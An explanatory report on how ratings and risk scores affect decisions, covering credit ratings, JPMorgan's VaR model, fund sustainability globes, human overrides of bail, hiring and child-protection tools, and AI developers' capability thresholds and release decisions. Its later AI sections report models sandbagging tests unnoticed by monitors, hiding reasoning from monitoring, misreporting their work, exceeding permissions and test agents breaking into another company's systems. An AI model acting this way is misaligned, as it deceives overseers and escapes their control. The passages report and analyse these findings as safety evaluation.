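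Section 939A also applies only to federal rules, so private contracts and investment policies can still refer to ratings. Companies still pay attention to them. McCombs School of Business' *Credit Ratings Can Shape Corporate Financial Decisions* describes research by Cesare Fracassi in which a policy change at Moody's made some companies look less risky, and those companies took on more debt. Agencies have also become more explicit about what would change a rating. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025) report in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* that 75% of S&P's rating reports now give thresholds based on financial ratios. A company that knows the threshold can manage its accounts to meet it.

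The 620 cut-off has changed in a similar way. Fannie Mae had no minimum score before 2008, but it later required at least 620 for loans submitted to its underwriting software. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed that minimum for new applications from 16 November 2025. Eligibility now depends on the software's analysis of many risk factors, so borrowers at 619 and 620 should be treated more alike. Lenders still receive an automated recommendation, but they can no longer explain it with a single public number.

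### JPMorgan's value at risk

Another alternative to an outside rating is to let a bank measure its own risk. The usual measure is *value at risk* (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A one-day 95% VaR of $100 million means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in 20.

Value at risk (VaR) does not measure how large losses beyond its cutoff could be. Suppose a trader makes $1 million on 99 days out of 100 and loses $500 million on the other. The 95% VaR shows no loss, because a loss occurs on only 1% of days, but the trader loses about $4 million a day on average.

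In early 2012 a London office of JPMorgan Chase was trading credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how the office exceeded its VaR limit in January and helped push the bank over its overall limit. The bank temporarily raised the overall limit, then approved a new VaR model for the office. When the new model took effect, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

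Meanwhile, the face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. Some of the contracts offset others, so risk may not have tripled, but it hadn't halved. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had run the model in spreadsheets, partly by copying and pasting figures. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

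The office had developed the new model itself, and the people the limit was supposed to restrain had a strong interest in it. That is reason enough to have someone else check a change that halves the reported risk. But a correct figure might not have stopped the trades. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly raised the limits or ignored the breaches.

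### Morningstar's globes

Ratings can also be powerful when no law requires anyone to act on them. In March 2016 Morningstar, a company that rates investment funds, began giving more than 20,000 funds between one and five globes for sustainability. The top 10% of funds in each category received five globes, and the bottom 10% received one. Morningstar based the globes on sustainability ratings of the companies each fund owned, although agencies often disagree about such ratings.

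In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019), Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman studied how investors responded when Morningstar began rating funds' sustainability from one to five globes. Over the next eleven months, funds with five globes gained more than $24 billion because of their rating, and funds with one globe lost more than $12 billion. Most of the information behind the ratings was already available, but it took work to find. Morningstar rated so many funds at once, and with so little warning, that the shift in money is hard to explain by anything else.

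Investors responded to Morningstar's globe ratings and mostly ignored the underlying scores and percentiles it also published. Money moved mainly in response to ratings of one or five globes, with little difference between two, three and four. In an experiment, people expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that those funds did.

A score written into a rule can keep its influence long after people have stopped believing it. In 2006, a bank that distrusted AAA ratings could refuse to buy the bonds, but the capital rule still applied to it. Ordinary mortgages required two and a half times as much capital as AAA securities made from them, so a sceptical bank had to compete with rivals that needed less capital. By contrast, an investor who loses faith in the globes can stop using them, as judges in Texas and Virginia seem to have done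 with risk scores.

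## Do people who override a score do better than the score?

In hiring and bail, people who overrode a score mostly made worse decisions than the score alone would have produced. About one bail judge in ten did better. Child-protection workers seem to have used their discretion more successfully, probably because they had important information that the score left out.

An override helps if the person knows something relevant that the score omits, but does harm if they are reacting to something irrelevant or following their own preferences.

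The more accurate a tool is, the more a person has to know to improve on its decisions. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who reverses ten of its decisions at random will, on average, correct one mistake and create nine. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the tool is wrong half the time, which is five times its usual error rate. If the tool is right only 60% of the time, she still has to pick cases in which it is wrong half the time, but its usual error rate is already 40%.

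### Why are overrides hard to evaluate?

Overrides run into the selective labels problem, since researchers see the outcome only of the option that someone chose. Suppose a judge and a tool would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but not the same 80:

| | Tool would release | Tool would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 70 people, of whom 10 misbehave | 10 people, of whom 3 misbehave |
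| Judge detains | 10 people, outcome unknown | 10 people, outcome unknown |

The judge releases 80 people, and 13 of them misbehave. The tool would have released 70 of the same people, plus ten whom the judge detained. The tool would have done better than the judge if fewer than three of those ten would have misbehaved, and worse if more than three would have. We can't observe how many would have, because the ten were in jail.

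The comparison also has to hold the number of releases constant. A judge who is more willing to take risks than the tool's designers will override it often, even if she agrees with it about who is riskier. The defendants she releases may then misbehave more often just because there are more of them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. They started with everyone whose score was at or below a given cut-off, all of whom a tool with that cut-off would release. The court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, so each judge saw a similar mix of these people, but some judges released more of them than others. If 12% of those released misbehave under judges who release 80% of the group, and 13% do under judges who release 90%, a straight line suggests 14% for a tool that releases everyone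 in the group. Repeating this for different cut-offs gives the tool's expected misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate. The estimate is most trustworthy when some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then doesn't have to extend far.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers have a similar problem, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green (best), yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they chose.

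A manager might pass over a green applicant for a good reason or a bad one. Hoffman and colleagues describe the value a manager places on an applicant as

(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is whatever else attracts the manager, and k is the manager's bias. Suppose one applicant has a = 10 and b = 0, and another has a = 8 and b = 8. An unbiased manager, with k = 0, hires the first. A manager with k = 0.25 values them at 7.5 and 8, so he hires the second. Mistakes fit the same formula, because b can also stand for a trait that the manager wrongly believes makes a good worker.

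If managers made exceptions only because they had better information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. For each person hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every higher-rated applicant who was not hired. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool. For example, a manager hiring four people from five greens, three yellows and two reds might choose three greens and one yellow. He passes over two greens for the yellow, which makes two exceptions. The worst possible choice, two reds and two yellows, would make 22, so his exception rate is 2 / 22, or about 9%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

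Workers hired by managers with high exception rates left sooner. A rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% less time in the job, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. Turnover matters in these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter on average, but by only about 9% at locations whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the mean.

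The firms didn't assign exception rates at random. The data also didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned him down would look as though he had overruled the test. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

The firms hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month, so the researchers could follow them too. Greens hired this way stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had chosen ahead of them, and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate is imprecise. In the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were giving up length of service for faster work.

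These results are good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but weaker evidence for banning exceptions, because some managers may have had real insight that doesn't show in the average. The job was also simple and solitary, so interviews may have revealed less than they would for a job that depends on teamwork or judgement.

### Bail judges who improved on the tool

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues looked for such people directly, analysing 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges responded to the tool, and release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But they also overrode it, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

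About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. On average, their discretion raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main result.

They also claim that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery, but this claim is much shakier. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that 14.7% would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, which means the judges jailed safer defendants than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and if the true figure were two points higher, the 9% would rise to about 20%.

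Money bail may explain much of the result. A judge sets the bail amount but doesn't decide who can pay it, so a risky defendant with money may go home while a safer one without it stays in jail. When Angelova and colleagues counted only releases that required no money, the share of judges who did worse than a lottery fell from 69% to 8%. Nearly all the judges still did worse than the tool.

The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so having other aims would be a weaker defence for them than for the Virginia judges, who had other aims when sentencing young people. The bail judges who predicted well also tended to produce smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk, so the others weren't simply giving up accuracy for fairness.

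### What set the better judges apart?

The better judges didn't override the tool less often than the others. Years of experience, a law degree, political affiliation, race and sex didn't predict which judges were better either, although the study had only 62 judges and could have missed some differences. A police career was the only clear predictor, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

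The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the tool lacked. For each group of judges, the researchers trained a model to predict release decisions from the recorded facts of a case, such as age, charges and previous arrests. The two models performed almost identically, so both groups apparently treated the recorded facts alike. The better judges made more accurate decisions than the model trained on their decisions, while the other judges made less accurate decisions than theirs. Unrecorded information from the hearing, such as a lawyer's account of the defendant's ties to the area, must have helped the better judges and misled the others.

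The two groups also reacted differently after a defendant on release committed a violent crime. Judges can become harsher after such a crime, even though it is almost no help in predicting what an unrelated defendant will do. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups has a standard error of roughly three points, so it could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that the better judges ignored more irrelevant information.

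Luck would produce some good records among 62 judges even if they were all equally skilled. However, a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, which suggests that the skill is real.

### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving a risk score from 1 to 20 to the child-protection workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect. The score summarised the family's past records but not the new allegation, so workers had information from the call that the score lacked. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

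A fault then caused the system to read some records as zeros and display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* calculated the true scores to test whether workers noticed. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the true score called for a mandatory investigation, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the displayed score.

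In that 11-to-15 band, investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the system had understated, compared with 15% of the other families they investigated. The workers' extra investigations therefore seem to have been worthwhile, although the investigators who decided whether to open a case were from the same agency.

Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Overstated scores below the top band made little difference to what workers did.

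The fault was also easier to catch than an ordinary bad prediction. Workers could open the original records and see history that the system had missed, and they had learned to read those records before the score existed. Someone trained only on the score might not check them. The study shows that people can protect a system against broken data, but not that they can tell when a working model is wrong about a family.

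Overrides can also affect who gets investigated. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues on the same Allegheny tool, which found that the tool's predictions would have led to racially biased decisions and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. In Kentucky, judges' overrides appear to have increased racial bias. A smaller racial gap in investigations also doesn't show that workers found more of the children in danger, which requires evidence about what happened to the children.

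### A trial that measured harm to children

*Better Together?* provides that evidence from a trial of 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers could consult a similar score for randomly chosen families. They heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, and knew that the score did not take the allegation into account. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records, so they did not have to rely on the agency's own view of whether it had been right.

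Children whose teams had the tool went to hospital with injuries 21% less often, a difference that on its own falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which just meets that standard. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial but not how to combine them, although most other ways of combining them gave similar results. The number of later calls about the same children didn't measurably change.

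The teams didn't achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of families with or without it, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Many of those children already had open cases or had recently had a visit, so another investigation might have added little. A risk score estimates risk, but not how much acting would help. The teams' notes suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history, which let them focus more on what had changed.

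The trial is fairly good evidence that workers with the score did better than workers without it. It is less certain that they did better than the score alone, because the county could not legally or practically automate the decisions. The researchers estimated the results of automated decisions and concluded that workers with the score would still have done better, in both efficiency and equity.

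The trial also provides tentative evidence that a score can correct human bias. Without the tool, workers investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had little more than 20 children.

### Radiologists and the wider evidence

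People who have both a score and other information don't necessarily combine them well. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 on an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without probabilities from an AI system. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same image.

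This second mistake can be serious. Suppose 10% of such patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A suspicious shadow multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to about 31%. If the AI reports the same shadow, that adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 31%. A radiologist who counts the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%.

Agarwal and colleagues suggested giving some cases to the AI and others to the radiologist, instead of having the radiologist combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment every time. This avoids errors in combining the two, but someone has to be able to tell in advance which cases should go to the AI and which to the radiologist.

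Reviews of laboratory work report similar results. A 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that compared people, an algorithm, and people helped by the algorithm on the same task. The assisted people did best in only 16. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a larger meta-analysis. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people had been better than the AI and to hurt where the AI had been better.

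That pattern is to be expected, because an accurate tool leaves few mistakes for a person to find. The meta-analysis covers experiments with older systems, so its average can't be applied to current ones. If tools have improved faster than the people using them, overriding a tool has become harder to justify on tasks where both have the same information. The Colorado trial, in its 2026 version, is an exception because the workers had information that the tool did not.

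### When should people be free to override?

The strongest reason to allow overrides is that people may have relevant information the tool can't use. In Colorado, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child's score is 1, and a high score doesn't justify an investigation if the allegation doesn't meet the legal standard for abuse or neglect. Following the score would be wrong in both cases. The college admissions officers, who had recommendation letters and school reports, may have been in a similar position. But extra information isn't enough, because most of the bail judges had it too and apparently used it badly.

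People also need to find out how their overrides turn out. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the workers they had chosen, so they had little chance to learn which exceptions were mistakes. A bail judge hears about people who commit crimes after release but never learns which of the people she detained would not have committed any. This one-sided feedback may be why experience didn't help.

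Accountability is harder to assess, because none of these studies varied it separately. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to disregard the highest scores, and they still did so about a third of the time. Requiring approval may discourage careless overrides. But Albright found signs that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the person making it, and if only overrides need defending, people may follow a score they believe is wrong. Also reviewing a sample of decisions that followed the score would reduce that temptation.

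A fixed rule makes more sense when the goal is narrow and measurable, the tool is fairly accurate, and the person's extra information is mostly noise. Hiring for a routine job comes close to meeting these conditions. A firm could also cap the number of exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel on when a cap is the best policy. Even a strict rule needs a way to correct wrong inputs, or a fault like Allegheny's would determine the outcome of cases unchecked. Staff could be allowed to stop a decision when a record is missing, but not to replace the prediction with their own.

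A court could in principle give the better judges more freedom to override the score, because they stayed better. It would first have to measure each judge's overrides, and the judges in this study averaged only about 600 cases each over nearly three and a half years. That is enough to show that judges differ, but it would often leave doubt about whether a particular judge is one of the better ones.

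## How have scores and ratings affected decisions to release, restrict or buy AI systems?

Risk levels have changed how AI developers release their most capable models, mostly by leading them to add safeguards and limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, but it cited the model's behaviour in tests rather than a capability level. Outside bodies also grade AI companies on safety, but there is no good evidence that those grades change what companies do or what customers buy.

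The evidence on how ratings affect decisions about AI systems is weaker than the evidence from courts and hospitals. Researchers could compare bail decisions made with and without a score, but a developer releases each model only once, so nobody can observe what it would have done if it had given the model a different rating. The developer also usually writes the only detailed account of the decision.

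### From test results to a level

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model's overall rating was its worst category rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall in 2024 because of its persuasive writing, although it was low in the other three categories. OpenAI rated each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

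OpenAI cut the four risk levels to two in April 2025, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). "High" now means an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means one that could open new routes. The company tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion from the framework and deals with it through other policies. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

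In 2023, the rating that determined whether OpenAI could release a model took the model's safeguards into account. The rating now covers only the model's capabilities, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. If it decides they are, it can sell a model rated Critical without breaking its own rules.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Unlike a judge deciding bail, the leaders have a commercial interest in the result.

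Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic promised not to train or release such models without them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses how much risk remains, and on published plans for future safety work. Google DeepMind uses *critical capability levels*, abilities that could make a model severely dangerous without precautions. It sets alert thresholds below those levels to give itself time to prepare.

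Most of these thresholds are described in words, while tests produce numbers. OpenAI defines High self-improvement as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one of its tests, a model must find the causes of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a score of 78.05% (32 of the 41 bugs) and places this below the company's "indicative" threshold for High. OpenAI had to use its own judgment to set that threshold, because no test can determine how many bugs a model must solve to count as equivalent to a good engineer.

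### What does "cannot rule out" mean?

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a higher risk level before they know that a model has reached it. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This makes sense if missing a dangerous ability is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. But whether a company can rule out a dangerous ability depends on its tests and on how much risk it will accept.

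Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. Their test detects this ability in 80% of the models that have it, and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If the new model shows no sign of the ability, the chance that it has it anyway is

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%.

Given the same test result, a company that accepts a 10% chance can rule the ability out, but a company that accepts only a 1% chance can't.

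A test is more likely to miss an ability if the model can hide it. If the test detects the ability in only 40% of the models that have it, the chance that a model has it despite a reassuring result rises to about 22%. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, which makes a reassuring result weaker evidence. The finding came from experiments that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that Astra hid anything in its real assessment.

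### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had applied that level to a release, and said this was a precaution. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

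Because of the level, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse more requests that could serve both research and weapons, and ran automated monitors on conversations about biology. It still began releasing the agent to paying subscribers on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI would probably have added some of these protections anyway, since it had said a month earlier that it expected future models to reach High in biology and was preparing for it. The framework's contribution may have been the deadline, because it required the safeguards to be ready before the launch.

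### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

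According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is rated Critical if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test's material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

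Irregular, an outside laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both sets of results can be right because "hardened" covers a range of defences. OpenAI's expert assessments also covered only one browser and one operating system, while its definition of Critical refers to "many" systems. Calling the model Critical was cautious, and I think most people would want OpenAI to err in that direction.

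Astra's rating affected when it was released, what safeguards it had and who could use it. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated the systems it ran on. Before staff could use the model, OpenAI required alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September and that ordinary paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

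The effect of the Critical level is hard to separate from that of an accident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI says it paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks because of the incident. OpenAI might have tightened security that summer even without a framework. But the rule that safeguards must cover development as well as release comes directly from the Critical level.

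OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as software that blocks suspicious conversations. The calculation still shows why a large improvement in refusals doesn't settle the question.

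Another test was designed to lure models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Even if the test were perfectly fair, a model with a true failure rate of about 3% could still show no failures in 100 runs.

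OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal incriminating information, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI's leaders still judged the safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report. Only a summary of that report is public, so outsiders can't check how the leaders weighed this result against the favorable ones.

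### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

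This was the only one of the four cases in which the developer withheld a model, and it did not give a capability level as the reason. Deception and exceeding permission aren't among the framework's three tracked categories. The cyber level may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model must prevent unauthorised actions by the model itself. A tendency to exceed instructions is more dangerous in a model that can break into computers, so OpenAI might have tolerated it in a less capable one.

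OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It was facing scrutiny over several security incidents, and its chief executive had joined calls that month for slower development. The tests may have been decisive, but OpenAI's account can't show whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the new model's system card, describes stricter procedures. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

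The new model reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and was the first that OpenAI released at High in self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it expanded its monitoring, strengthened containment during internal training and limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a smaller approved group. The levels again came with tighter safeguards and access, but OpenAI still released the model.

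GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to an acceptable level, or may have decided to tolerate more of it. Jain described the standard in words, so an outsider can't tell how much omission is too much.

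Outside testers also disagreed about the model's ability in biology. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. The blogger suspects that the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. There is little evidence for this, but the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, which makes any conclusion that it falls short of Critical in biology less certain.

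### Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low", where an earlier system card had used "very low". Only the wording appears to have changed, since Anthropic still released the model and no known rule attaches different safeguards to the two ratings.

The admission is still informative, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the risk of its own product. But the size of the increase is unclear. "Low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or ten times as much, and readers in the climate experiment gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability when they saw no numbers. With a capability threshold, the developer is at least supposed to act when a model crosses it.

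### Legal thresholds and tiers

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training, which is much easier to calculate. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

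A common approximation for the number of operations is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable values in a model and tokens are pieces of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. Training it on 20 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over. The extra text might add little dangerous ability, while a smaller model trained on better data could be more dangerous and stay below. Computing power is a crude measure of risk, but a developer can estimate it before training begins and has less room to argue about it than about a test of weapons knowledge.

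The threshold determines who has to follow the rules, but it is little help in judging which models are safe enough to release. To make that judgement, developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to define measurable risk tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They must also explain when they would consider a risk acceptable. Because the companies write the tiers themselves, much of the judgement stays with them.

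The law has still affected what companies cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet the European code and California's law on advanced AI. It covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its separate Preparedness Framework in 2025. It also uses legal thresholds for computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not.

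California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely so that they are harder to break.

Governments can also restrict a model without using a risk tier or score. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The order cited national security and stopped access to a model that Anthropic's own process had cleared for release. No published rating appears to have triggered the order.

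### How binding are the companies' frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

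The low scores depend partly on the standard used. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and based their criteria on a proposal that some of them helped write. They compare a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and they score what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The 54% is a fairer benchmark because it includes only practices that some AI company had already adopted.

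The detailed findings are more useful than the total scores for understanding release decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. These gaps make it hard for outsiders to judge a "cannot rule out" decision or a finding that safeguards are sufficient.

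Companies have also weakened their commitments to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as a common element a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before safeguards are ready. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

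The companies argue that a careful developer that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. This has some force, but Stelling and colleagues point out that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards together. If each company's framework lets it relax its standards when another company does, a lapse at one company can weaken standards at all of them.

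Even after the weakening that the institute described, OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and shelved a model in September. A security incident and poor results on alignment tests led to those decisions. A company with weaker promises may therefore still stop, but the choice is left to its leaders at a time when stopping is expensive. The promises may soon change again, since OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross the original thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

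### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven experts then graded each company in each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The final score is an average of their grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

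| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

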